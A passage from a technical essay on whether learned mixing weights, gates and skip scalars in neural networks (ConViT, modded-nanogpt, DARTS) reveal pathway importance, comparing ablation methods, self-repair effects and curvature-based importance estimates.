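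d'Ascoli and colleagues also found that the number of layers that still used position grew with model size, from four in ConViT-Ti to five in ConViT-S and six in ConViT-B. They suggest that larger models benefit more from the convolutional start. That is thin evidence, because the three models differ by one layer each and also have different numbers of heads (4, 9 and 16), so they start by imitating filters of different sizes.

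### Gates in converted convolutional networks

A follow-up paper, *Transformed CNNs* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2021), started from trained convolutions instead of random ones. It replaced the 3 × 3 convolutions in the last stage of a trained image network with ConViT's gated layers. Each of the nine heads took over one position of the old filter and its trained weights. The network then trained for another 50 epochs.

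In the largest example analysed, which had four such layers, the mean gate of the first layer quickly rose from 0.73 to nearly 1, so that layer became more convolutional than at the start. In the other three, most heads ended up using content. The head that looked at the central pixel stayed convolutional in all four layers. The rise in the first layer is more informative than a gate that stays high, because training had to raise the gate above its starting value.

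d'Ascoli and colleagues gave the gates a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand times that of the other parameters, to encourage the network to leave its convolutional configuration. A high learning rate doesn't favour content over position in itself, as the first layer shows, but it can make the outcome depend on what happens early. The learning rate warmed up over five epochs. Even if the gates followed the same warm-up, Adam could have taken one from 0.73 to 0.007 in about 900 steps, which is less than one epoch. By then the new query and key matrices had barely begun to train. Repeating the run with a lower learning rate for the gates would show whether the same heads switch to content.

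In the follow-up, the same network fine-tuned for the same number of epochs without attention reached 83.9%, compared with 84.3% with attention. Most heads in three layers had switched to content attention, but fine-tuning without it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. On images with added noise, blur and similar damage, the converted network scored 58.6% and the original 53.6%. That gap includes the effect of fine-tuning, but it suggests that the pathway's importance also depends on the test images.

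### Three kinds of scalar in modded-nanogpt

Competitors in modded-nanogpt try to train a language model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The "medium" track uses a model with 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. In August 2025, Sebastian Müller, who publishes as snimu, plotted all of the model's trained scalars over one training run.

| Kind | Formula | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
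| Skip weight λ | $x_b \leftarrow x_b + \lambda x_a$ | from layer 2 to 11, 4 to 10, and 6 to 9 |
| Stream weight a and embedding weight b | $x \leftarrow a x + b x_0$ | the input of every layer |
| Value weights c and d | $v \leftarrow c v + d e$ | every layer with attention; d only in the first and last three layers |

Here x is the residual stream, $x_0$ is the embedding of the current token (the vector the network starts from), v is the value vector inside attention, and e is an extra embedding of the same token.

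Two of the value-weight curves are easy to misread. In the middle layers, d never changes because the code doesn't use it there, so its gradient is always zero. The weight c rises to about 6 or 7 in the same layers, but no other value term is mixed with it there, so by scale symmetry its rise doesn't show which pathway matters. The rise may have more to do with how the optimiser controls the size of the matrix, as with the multipliers in the Falcon models.

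Where both value weights are in use, snimu reports that the extra embedding has about 10% of the total weight in layers 0 to 2, 25% in layers 13 and 14, and 45% in layer 15. These figures would be contribution shares only if v and e had equal lengths and didn't overlap.

A related design shows how much the size of a pathway can affect such weights. Su (2026), in *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, trained 450-million-parameter language models in which every layer mixes its own queries, keys, values and gate inputs with a fixed set computed from the embeddings. All the mixing weights start at 0.5. About three times as many of the fixed set's weights ended below 0.001 when the set was not normalised as when it was. Perplexity was 14.64 for a model with gated attention and no fixed set, 14.30 with the unnormalised set and 14.13 with the normalised set. The unnormalised set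 therefore brought two-thirds of the improvement that the normalised set did, although its weights alone might suggest that it was mostly useless.

### What a skip weight skips

The three skip weights started at 1 and ended at about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, in the order of the table. snimu takes half of each weight as the percentage by which the layers in between are skipped (20%, 25% and 15%) and concludes that the middle layers contribute relatively little to the output.

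The trouble is that the later state already contains the earlier one. Ignoring the stream and embedding weights, $x_b = x_a + u$, where u is the sum of what the layers in between have added. The skip changes this to

$$(1+\lambda)x_a + u$$

so u isn't removed at all. Its weight relative to the earlier state falls from 1 to 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 1 this is a half, which agrees with snimu's 50%. For 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 the reductions are 29%, 33% and 23%, somewhat more than half of λ.

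Because the skips are nested, their effects also add up. By layer 11, the state after layer 2 has a weight of 1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.2. The outputs of layers 3 and 4 have a weight of 1.8, those of layers 5 and 6 a weight of 1.3, and those of layers 7 to 10 a weight of 1. So the middle layers do count for less, as snimu says, but only if the layers' outputs are about the same size. snimu notes that larger outputs could make up for the skips and that the run didn't measure output size.

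The stream weights are another reason that no percentage can be read from the skip weights alone. By the end of the run, the stream weight at layer 8 was negative, and all three skips pass over that layer. After layer 8, the direct copy of the earlier layers' output therefore has a minus sign, while the skips add a copy with a plus sign. If the stream weights were 1 at layer 7 and −0.3 at layer 8, a skip weight of 0.3 would make the two copies of layer 6's state cancel exactly, and almost nothing of that state would get through.

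### Two weights that changed sign

The stream weights at layers 8 and 15 both crossed zero late in training, at about the same time. snimu points out that the validation loss did not spike. If so, each crossing would serve as an ablation without a separate experiment, because the incoming stream contributes nothing when its weight is zero.

This is believable at layer 8. Layer 7's output reaches the rest of the network only through layer 8's stream weight, so it has no effect when that weight is zero. Earlier layers' outputs can still reach the rest of the network through the skips. Layer 7 has no attention, and the network had many steps to adapt as the weight fell. The zero crossing would then be evidence that the network could work without layer 7 at that stage, given time to adjust.

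At layer 15, the last one, the same reasoning implies that the whole network is a single layer working on embeddings. No skip passes over that layer, so with a stream weight of exactly zero, nothing that layers 0 to 14 compute can reach the output. snimu draws this conclusion and calls it remarkable. But a one-layer network could hardly match the loss of a sixteen-layer one, so the missing spike needs another explanation.

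Later runs of the same contest code measured validation loss only every 125 steps, according to *modded nanogpt backout* (snimu, 2025). If the August run did the same, a short spike in the loss could have occurred between two measurements. The stream may also have had a much larger norm than the embedding. The stream's contribution would then be small only when its weight was extremely close to zero, and an optimiser step might have jumped over that range. Logging the contribution norms, or the loss at every step around the crossing, would settle the question.

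The same problem affects the claim that almost 80% of the last layer's input consists of embeddings. This figure is the embedding weight divided by the sum of the two absolute weights, so it leaves out the lengths of the two vectors and doesn't measure the embedding's share of the input. Later in the same post, snimu gives the embedding about 50% at the same place, which isn't a measured share either.

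### Turning points and schedules

snimu plotted the learning rate and the sequence length alongside the weights, which makes it possible to see what else was changing. The learning rate was constant for about 2,000 steps and then fell linearly to zero. The sequence length, which here governs how far back attention can reach, grew for about 2,000 steps, stayed constant for about 2,000, and grew again to the end.

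The stream weights rose relative to the embedding weights until about step 2,000. Both schedules change at that point, so we can't tell from the curves which one mattered. The sequence length began to grow again at around step 4,000. Soon afterwards, the embedding weight overtook the stream weight at layer 14, followed by the two sign changes. Sequence length is the more likely cause of these later changes, because only its schedule has a bend there. snimu asks whether weighting the embedding more heavily helps the model handle longer sequences.

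The idea is reasonable, but the learning rate was also falling throughout this period, and a slow process that began earlier could have ended at step 4,000 by coincidence. Moving the second increase to step 3,000 in one run and step 5,000 in another would test the idea. snimu warns that all the results come from a single run, and this matters more for the changes of sign than for the smooth declines in the skip weights.

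### Later runs and removals

The medium track has a much better log for two other scalars. In October 2025, snimu added the state after layer 11 to the final state, just before the model predicts the next token:

$$x \leftarrow a\,\text{norm}(x_{15}) + b\,\text{norm}(x_{11})$$

The weights started at 1 and 0. In each of 22 runs, they followed smooth curves to nearly the same values, which averaged 0.802 and −0.279. This rules out the random seed as an explanation for the negative sign.

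snimu takes the result as support for an idea from Larry Dial, another competitor. Every layer's output serves the later layers as context, but the residual stream also carries it into the final prediction, where it may do harm. Subtracting part of it at the end would free the earlier layers to concentrate on supplying context.

Even though each state is normalised, how much the network subtracts depends on the states' original lengths as well as the weights. The final state contains the state after layer 11. If the two states were equally long, weights of 0.802 and −0.279 remove about 35% of the layer 11 state. If the final state was twice as long, dividing by its length halves the copy inside it, so the same weights remove about 70%.

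The values also depend on how the sum is set up. When a was fixed at 1, b ended up between −0.52 and −0.58, although −0.35 would have given the same proportions as before. That version had a noticeably higher loss. When snimu added the states of 2 to 13 layers to the output instead of one, the average weight for layer 11 became positive.

Overlap between the states can produce this reversal. Suppose the states after layers 10, 11 and 12 have weights of −0.3, 0.2 and −0.3, and each layer only adds its output to the previous state. The state after layer 12 also contains layer 11's output, so the total weight on that output is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The network subtracts it even though the weight labelled "layer 11" is positive. When pathways overlap, it's better to work out the total weight on each layer's output before interpreting a sign.

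snimu also trained variants to test the idea itself. Putting a ReLU on the layer 11 state, which prevents exact subtraction, removed the benefit, and adding a trained matrix after the ReLU only brought the loss back to the original baseline. This fits the idea of subtraction better than the alternative that the output needs extra information from layer 11. Blocking the gradient through the new connection also removed the benefit, but snimu could not decide which explanation that favoured.

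The change let the model reach the target in 5,550 steps instead of 5,590. Although the weight of −0.28 appears in all 22 runs, it shortened training by less than 1%.

Dial (ClassicLarry, 2025) then adapted the method to the contest's smaller model. To choose a layer, he first trained a version with one coefficient per layer. The first eight coefficients were positive, between 0.20 and 0.54, and the last three were negative. He decided to subtract the state recorded at layer 8. snimu had chosen layer 11 of the medium model by training once with each layer and comparing losses, which is slower but measures the benefit directly.

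The final version for the smaller model has a single coefficient. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) reports that the model learns to subtract 50% of what the first two-thirds of the layers contribute. But the code that ClassicLarry submitted starts that coefficient at 0.5, so the final value is poor evidence that the model learned it. The medium track's coefficient, which started at 0, is better evidence that some subtraction helps.

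Starting values matter for the skip weights too. The same summary describes replacing skips that started at full strength with sigmoid gates that started at 0.18. With the gates, the model learned more slowly at first but ended up better, which the summary attributes to deeper pathways forming. The skips in the August log started at 1, so their final values of 0.3 to 0.5 may partly reflect that starting value.

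In November 2025, ClassicLarry removed four of the smaller model's five skips. Also removing the fifth, which ran from layer 4 to layer 7, raised the loss by about 0.0025, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0010 over ten runs of the new version. So the fifth skip was worth keeping and the other four apparently weren't, although he made other changes in the same update. He didn't report the skips' final weights, so we can't tell whether the one worth keeping had the largest weight.

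He did report the final stream and embedding weights. All are positive, so the changes of sign in snimu's run don't appear in this smaller model. The first layer's two weights can't be interpreted separately, because the stream at that layer is the embedding and only the sum of the weights affects the output. Both weights always receive the same gradient, so they stayed exactly 1.1 apart as the stream weight went from 1.1 to 6.0209 and the embedding weight from 0 to 4.9209.

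From the second layer on, the embedding weight is about 2 to 10 times the stream weight. Snimu's method divides each weight by the sum of the two, which would make the embedding 70% to 91% of every layer's input. This calculation leaves out the embeddings already in the stream. Counting only the copies that these weights add, the stream reaching the last layer holds about 18 units of the embedding, and that layer's weight adds another 3.2.

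ClassicLarry focuses on the stream weights, which multiply together from layer to layer. He takes them to be about 0.5 in layers 2 to 8 and estimates that the first layer's output has been multiplied by $0.5^7$, or about 0.008, by layer 8. The product of the actual weights is 0.034, more than four times as much, because several of them are well above 0.5. His conclusion that early outputs fade still holds for the direct path, provided the early outputs aren't much longer vectors than the later ones. The embedding weights and the skip bring back some of the early information by other paths.

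nanochat, a small open-source language model project, has the same two scalars in each layer. Wang (2026) describes their starting values, which decrease with depth from 1.15 to 1.05 for the stream and from 0.20 to 0.05 for the embedding. A plot of the trained values could therefore show more use of the embedding in early layers just because the weights started that way. Plotting the change from each layer's own starting value would avoid the confusion.

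A model can learn values for scalars it doesn't need. By February 2026 the smaller model had gained another set of scalars, which scaled attention's output before it was added to the stream. chrisjmccormick (2026), in *New Record*, removed them from most layers because they looked redundant with the value weights. The average loss over four runs went from 3.2782 to 3.2788, a change well within the variation between runs.

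He had first tried multiplying each scalar into the matrix before it, which is mathematically equivalent, and the loss got significantly worse. He suspects that such effects come from accumulated rounding errors. So in this code, a small change in loss after removing a scalar may be unrelated to the pathway it controlled.

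## Testing a reading by intervention

Removing a pathway from a trained network means putting something in its place, even if that is only a vector of zeros. The measured effect depends on the replacement, so the intervention should match the claim being tested. In the table, $a_i^0$ is the weight's starting or neutral value.

| Intervention | Formula | What it tests | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
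| Set the weight to zero | $a_i \to 0$ | Whether the trained network needs the contribution | Later layers get inputs unlike any in training, often at a different scale |
| Replace the contribution with its average | $a_i f_i(x) \to E[a_i f_i]$ | Whether the part that varies with the input matters | The average can itself mislead later layers |
| Mask one softmax source and rescale the rest | $a_i \to 0$, $a_j \to a_j/(1-a_i)$ | Whether the other sources can serve in its place | The other weights rise, most of all when $a_i$ was large |
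| Reset the weight | $a_i \to a_i^0$ | Whether the learned value matters | The rest of the network has adapted to the learned value |
| Freeze the weight and retrain | $a_i = a_i^0$ at every step | Whether the weight has to be trainable | The pathway's output can change scale to compensate |
| Remove the pathway and fine-tune | $a_i = 0$, then train the rest | Whether other pathways can take over | The result depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts |

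Freezing and fine-tuning require more training, but they are the only interventions that let the other pathways adapt. Fine-tuning also needs a control network, left intact and trained for the same number of extra steps. The other interventions need only forward passes through a saved checkpoint.

### Why zeroing can mislead

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output. In the three-pathway example at the start, pathway A always contributed 5, and zeroing it did no harm because the next step recomputed the average before subtracting it. If that step subtracted a fixed 5 instead, zeroing A would raise the squared error by 25, even though A carries no information about the input. Replacing A's contribution with its average would not change the error.

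*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference between zeroing and averaging by splitting a component's output into its average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing removes both parts, while averaging removes only the deviation, so the two methods should agree when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods by ablating small groups of units in several language models. In five models with average activations near zero, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Logging each pathway's average output is therefore useful, because zeroing and averaging may disagree when that average is large.

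In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) describe two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. The replacement can delete information that later layers need, or it can insert false information, for instance by resembling the output for a different input. To reduce the second effect, they use gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage. No constant carries information about the input, so any extra damage from using zero or the average output instead must come from false information.

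Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. They replaced each component's output with zero, with its average, or with the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing and 33.0% as much as averaging. The ranking of the components also depended on the replacement. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from a reference ablation, which takes each component's output from the same sentence with different names. The correlation with the reference ranking was 0.590 for zeroing, 0.825 for averaging and 0.907 for the best constant. The reference disturbs the network much less than zeroing does, but it isn't a true measure of importance.

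Zeroing also changes the total scale. It usually shortens the residual stream, and the normalisation before the output then stretches whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the consequence for the logit of the correct next token (its score before the softmax). Let D be the ablated component's direct effect, the part of the logit that its own output supplies. If nothing else responds to the ablation, then

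$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

where S and S′ are the sizes of the stream before and after. Suppose the logit is 15, the component supplies 0.2 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.20, so the logit rises by 0.10 even though the component was helping. In one attention head of a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 on every token after zeroing and on 91% of tokens after swapping in the head's output from another text. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeroing or holding the normalisation factor at its original value.

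Masking a softmax source keeps the sum of the weights at 1, but it causes another distortion. The mixture y changes by

$$\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(y - f_i)$$

The fraction is 0.11 for a weight of 0.1 and 1.5 for a weight of 0.6. A weight six times as large can therefore cause a disturbance more than thirteen times as large. This biases the test towards confirming that large weights matter. Masking a source that equals the mixture changes nothing, whatever its weight. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, uses this intervention on softmax weights over blocks of layers, and warns that a source with no measurable effect may carry information that other sources can supply.

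### The same matrices with two replacements

The result of an intervention can depend heavily on what replaces the original matrices. When Zhao and colleagues reset the stream-mixing matrices in layers 0 to 21 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the identity, perplexity rose by 41.4%. Fixing each matrix at its average over a set of texts raised perplexity by only 0.2%. The early layers therefore need to mix the streams, but the mixing hardly needs to depend on the input.

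In layers 22 to 42, where the matrices were already close to the identity, resetting them worsened performance by only 1.9%. The trained network barely uses the mixing in these layers, though it might have benefited from learning to mix more.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the smaller reading or writing weights for each token and scaled up the rest to keep their sum the same. Removing the smallest of the four raised perplexity by less than 3%. Removing the two smallest writing weights raised it by 14.0% and lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 95.8% to 58.2%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed at 85.4%, so someone who tested only on MMLU could have concluded that two writing weights per token were enough.

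### Why a small effect can mislead

An ablation may do little damage because the rest of the network makes up for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that the model could complete only by recalling a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer, they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts, measured the change in the logit of the model's preferred next token, and compared this change with the layer's direct effect.

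For most prompts and layers, the ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect. It should have lowered it by at least that much if later layers only lost useful input. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more, as layer 20 did after the ablation of layer 18. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that supplied 1.0 would appear to supply 0.3.

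Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, causes models to learn to compensate, but this model was trained without it. The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear function of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the response at that layer came from feed-forward layers whose opposing effect weakened, so the metaphor of a lost head growing back doesn't fit it well.

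The two kinds of response have different implications for reliance. Suppose a pathway adds 1 to a logit and a later pathway, responding to it, subtracts 0.7. Removing the first pathway also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3, the pair's entire net contribution. Now suppose the later pathway is a backup that contributes 0 normally and 0.7 when the first is missing. Removing the first pathway again lowers the logit by 0.3, but removing both would lower it by 1. A researcher can tell the cases apart by measuring the later pathway's contribution before the ablation, or by removing both pathways.

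Later studies found both opposing and backup components. Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that compensation was partial, but varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the effect removed. Normalisation alone offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as only a rough guide. They argue that ablation can still identify the important components, because a few matter far more than the rest. This argument is weaker for a layer with two or three pathways of similar importance, where partial compensation could reverse their ranking. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation for three ablated heads in GPT-2 Small to two heads that normally suppress the predicted word.

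In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensation is already active in the intact network. They studied four language models that judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict, and Ahmad and colleagues moved those neurons' activations in steps from the normal value to the value for the opposite statement. A backup that switches on would respond suddenly, but 68 of the 81 downstream directions tested responded roughly linearly. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. These proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions associated with words for truth and falsehood. On a second task, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences with the right name, seven of the ten attention heads they could test also responded roughly linearly, and all seven opposed the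 signal.

Their framework also shows why zeroing can have opposite effects on different inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting it to 2 on both removes the difference. Setting it to 0 on the true statement moves it past the value for the false one, but setting it to 0 on the false statement exaggerates the original signal. With a mixing weight, it is easy to test several replacement values, because multiplying the weight by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 traces a curve in four forward passes.

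Some backups become visible only after an ablation. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads help to copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing them reduces the model's margin for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

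To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each candidate u twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a set S of primary components:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of } u \text{ without } S - \text{effect of } u \text{ with } S$$

This score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact network. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the network performs.

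Joint damage can exceed the sum of the single effects even without a backup. In the two-branch model, removing the branches one at a time raises the squared error by 0.36 and 0.64, but removing both raises it by 1.86. Neither branch responds to the other's removal, but their outputs overlap, so squaring the combined error gives more than the sum of the two squared errors. Measuring a logit instead of the loss avoids this problem, since contributions to a logit add up when nothing else responds.

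### Removing two residual streams and restoring one

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, used paired ablations to compare the four residual streams of a 781-million-parameter language model. At one layer at a time, they zeroed two streams and then restored one of them to its original values. They held the mixing matrices at their values from the intact run, so the mixing weights couldn't respond. The damage K was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities had moved from those of the intact model. When stream i returns and stream j stays at zero,

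$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{K(j \text{ removed})}{K(i \text{ and } j \text{ removed})}$$

The table gives averages over the model's 36 layers.

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

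Streams 1 and 3 have similar contents, but restoring stream 3 recovers 15.9 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. Peng and colleagues conclude that similar streams aren't necessarily interchangeable. The gaps are even larger when stream 1 is paired with stream 0 or stream 2, and restoring stream 1 always recovers less.

Restoring a stream exactly is the same as never removing it, so each recovery percentage also describes a single ablation. Restoring stream 3 recovers 82.4%, so removing stream 1 alone does 17.6% as much damage as removing both. Removing stream 3 alone does 33.4% as much, so stream 3 is the more important of the two by ordinary ablation.

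Overlap between the effects of streams 0 and 2 could produce most of the high recovery in both directions that Peng and colleagues interpret as redundancy. For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is roughly quadratic in the change to the logits. If removing either stream changed the logits by the same vector, removing both would double the change and quadruple the divergence. Restoring either one would then give 75% recovery, even though neither stream compensates for the loss of the other.

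Under this approximation, the damage from the two single ablations must add up to at least half of the joint damage. Streams 0 and 2 are the only pair below that limit, at 44.6%, which gives the redundancy claim some support. The margin is small, though, and the approximation may be inaccurate for a change as large as zeroing half of the streams.

The results also come from one weakly trained model, which had seen about 3.2 billion tokens and passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. Peng and colleagues don't compare the recovery percentages with the streams' mixing weights, which leaves open whether the weights would have shown that stream 1 was the least important.

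### A cheap estimate of the effect

The loss near a trained weight gives an estimate of what would happen if the weight were zero. Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the weight a, and let h be its curvature, or second derivative. A Taylor expansion gives

$$L(0) - L(a) \approx -a g + \tfrac{1}{2} h a^2$$

At convergence g is zero, so only the second term remains. A weight of 0.9 with a curvature of 0.02 has an estimated effect of 0.008, while a weight of 0.2 with a curvature of 2 has an estimated effect of 0.04. The smaller weight is about five times as important because the loss is much more sensitive to it.

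Scale symmetry doesn't affect this estimate. If the mixing weight a halves and the pathway's output doubles, the curvature becomes four times as large and a² a quarter as large, so their product stays the same. The estimate is exact for squared error when the network's output is a weighted sum of the pathways, as in the two-branch model.

The formula comes from pruning, which means removing weights to make a network smaller. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces it to Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 method by LeCun and colleagues. If all weights had the same curvature, the formula would rank them by absolute size, as *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes. Ranking mixing weights by size therefore amounts to assuming that their curvatures are equal.

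Optimal Brain Damage makes two further assumptions, according to *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020): that training has converged and that the weights don't interact. Neither is safe here. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) observes that the gradient term may not vanish in practice, and it certainly matters at an early checkpoint, so the estimate should include it. For two weights removed together, the curvature term becomes

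$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(h_{11}a_1^2 + 2h_{12}a_1a_2 + h_{22}a_2^2\right)$$

where $h_{12}$ measures how much a change in one weight alters the gradient on the other. Adding up the single estimates leaves out the middle term.

The biggest danger is that the curvature may change as the weight goes to zero. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) warns that the estimate can be far off when the weight isn't small, and mixing weights are often large. Suppose a single pathway with mixing weight a = 1 supplies the whole margin between two classes, a logit difference of 10a in favour of the right one. The right class then has a probability of almost 1, so the loss is nearly flat around a = 1, and the estimated increase from removing the pathway is 0.003, including the gradient term. Setting a to 0 makes the two classes equally likely and raises the loss by 0.69, about 250 times the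 estimate.

For a sigmoid gate, g and h have to be derivatives with respect to the gate, not its raw parameter, because setting the raw parameter to 0 gives a gate of 0.5. For a softmax, an estimate of the effect of masking a weight has to account for the resulting rise in the other weights.

With only a few pathways, the estimate may not save any computation over ablating them. Measuring one curvature by moving the weight slightly up and down takes two forward passes beyond the one through the intact network, while an actual ablation takes one. The estimate becomes worthwhile with thousands of gates, because automatic differentiation can process them together. In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, scoring a network's weights this way took six to seven times as long as a single backward pass.

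With a moderate number of pathways, it can also be useful to compute the whole matrix H of second derivatives. Twelve mixing weights give only 78 distinct entries. At convergence, the effect of removing weight i and then refitting all the other mixing weights is approximately

$$\frac{a_i^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{ii}}$$

This is the formula behind Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 successor to Optimal Brain Damage. In the two-branch model, it exactly reproduces the errors after refitting. In a real network, it underestimates how much the network could recover, because fine-tuning can also change the pathways.

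### Importance curves over checkpoints

Repeating the ablations at several checkpoints gives an importance curve to plot beside each weight's trajectory. The ablations should use the same probe batch and the same kind of replacement at every checkpoint. If the replacement is the pathway's average output, it has to be recomputed each time, since that output changes during training.

Ablating each of 12 pathways separately at 10 checkpoints takes 120 evaluations, plus 10 for the intact networks. Ablating every pair as well adds 66 evaluations per checkpoint, or 660 in all, which brings the total to 790. At three seconds per evaluation, the earlier estimate for a 120-million-parameter model with a large probe batch, this takes about 40 minutes, compared with 6.5 minutes without the pairs.

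Following the idea of Gong and colleagues, one can instead remove the pathway with the largest single effect at each checkpoint and then also ablate each of the other 11 in turn, which adds 110 evaluations in total rather than 660. Both plans can miss a backup that responds only when several pathways are gone, as in GPT-2 Small, but testing every combination would take 4,096 evaluations per checkpoint.

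The weights and effects have different units, so it's best to compare their ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between pathway i's two ranks and there are no ties, the rank correlation over n pathways is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

When two rankings of 12 items are unrelated, their correlation falls beyond ±0.59 about one time in twenty by chance. The probe batch also adds noise, especially when many effects are close to zero. A simple check for this noise is to split the batch in half and rank the effects in each half. If the rankings from the two halves barely agree, a poor match between the effects and the weights is weak evidence against the weights.

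Two curves that both rise throughout training will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so it's better to compare their changes from one checkpoint to the next. If a weight rises while its ablation effect stays flat, the weight may only be compensating for a matrix whose entries are shrinking. If the effect rises while the weight stays flat, the pathway's output may have grown, or later layers may have come to depend on it more. The logged output norms can help distinguish these two explanations.

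## Architecture search: when the largest weight picks the wrong operation

Architecture search keeps only the operations with the largest mixing weights. If the wrong operation has the largest weight, the final network makes more errors, so its test error measures how well the weights showed which operations to keep.

### How DARTS chooses

The best-known version is DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018). It designs a cell, a small block that the final network repeats many times. An image cell has two inputs and four nodes, and each node sums the outputs of both inputs and all earlier nodes. That makes 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 connections, or edges.

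Every edge has the same eight candidates: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling (the maximum or the average over a small window), a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, and a zero operation that outputs nothing. The search then goes as follows:

1. All the candidates on an edge run at once, and a softmax mixes their outputs. Its raw parameters start at zero, so every candidate starts with the same weight.
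2. A gradient step changes the mixing weights to lower the loss on one half of the training images.
3. Another step changes the rest of the network to lower the loss on the other half. These two steps alternate for 50 epochs.
4. The program keeps the operation with the largest weight on each edge, ignoring zero, and then the two strongest incoming edges of each node.
5. It throws away all the trained parameters, builds a larger network from the chosen cell and trains it from scratch.

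The supernet is the network in steps 1 to 3, with all its candidates running. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still gives the largest-weight rule for the last step of the search.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, the final network had a test error of 2.76%, or 3.00% with a faster approximation of step 2. The best of 24 randomly chosen cells had an error of 3.29%. The weights therefore helped, but they didn't determine the final cell alone. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times, trained each resulting cell briefly from scratch, and kept the best one.

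During the search, the batch normalisation layers have no trained scale factors. This removes most of the scale symmetry, so the failures below need another explanation. Liu and colleagues tried training the mixing weights together with everything else on all the data, as is usual in ordinary networks. The error rose to 3.56%, worse than random choice, so training the weights on separate images seems to have made them a better guide.

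The weights often end up nearly tied. In four searches by Chu, Zhou and colleagues (*Fair DARTS*, 2019), the largest weights were only about 0.3 and the smallest were above 0.1. On one edge, three operations had weights of 0.176, 0.174 and 0.170, and four others had weights between 0.112 and 0.132. The effective number of operations there is about 6.8 out of 7, so keeping only one deletes most of what the edge was computing. At DARTS's usual learning rate, Adam could reverse the order of the top two in about 20 of the search's roughly 19,500 steps. *ZO-DARTS++* (2025) reports that the weights in most of the methods it compares also stay so close together that their ranks change easily.

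A wider lead doesn't guarantee that the largest weight picks the right operation either. In *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation*, Zhou, El-Khamy and Song (2025) measured the gap between the top two weights on the edge where it was smallest, over ten searches. The gap averaged 0.06 for ordinary DARTS and 0.01 for their variant, yet skip connections came to dominate in ordinary DARTS and not in the variant.

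### Keeping one operation and training on

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested the largest-weight rule in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*. They defined an operation's strength as the supernet's validation accuracy after they delete every other operation on its edge and train the remaining network until it converges again. On randomly chosen edges, ranking operations by weight often gave a different order from ranking them by strength, and some operations with small weights were among the strongest.

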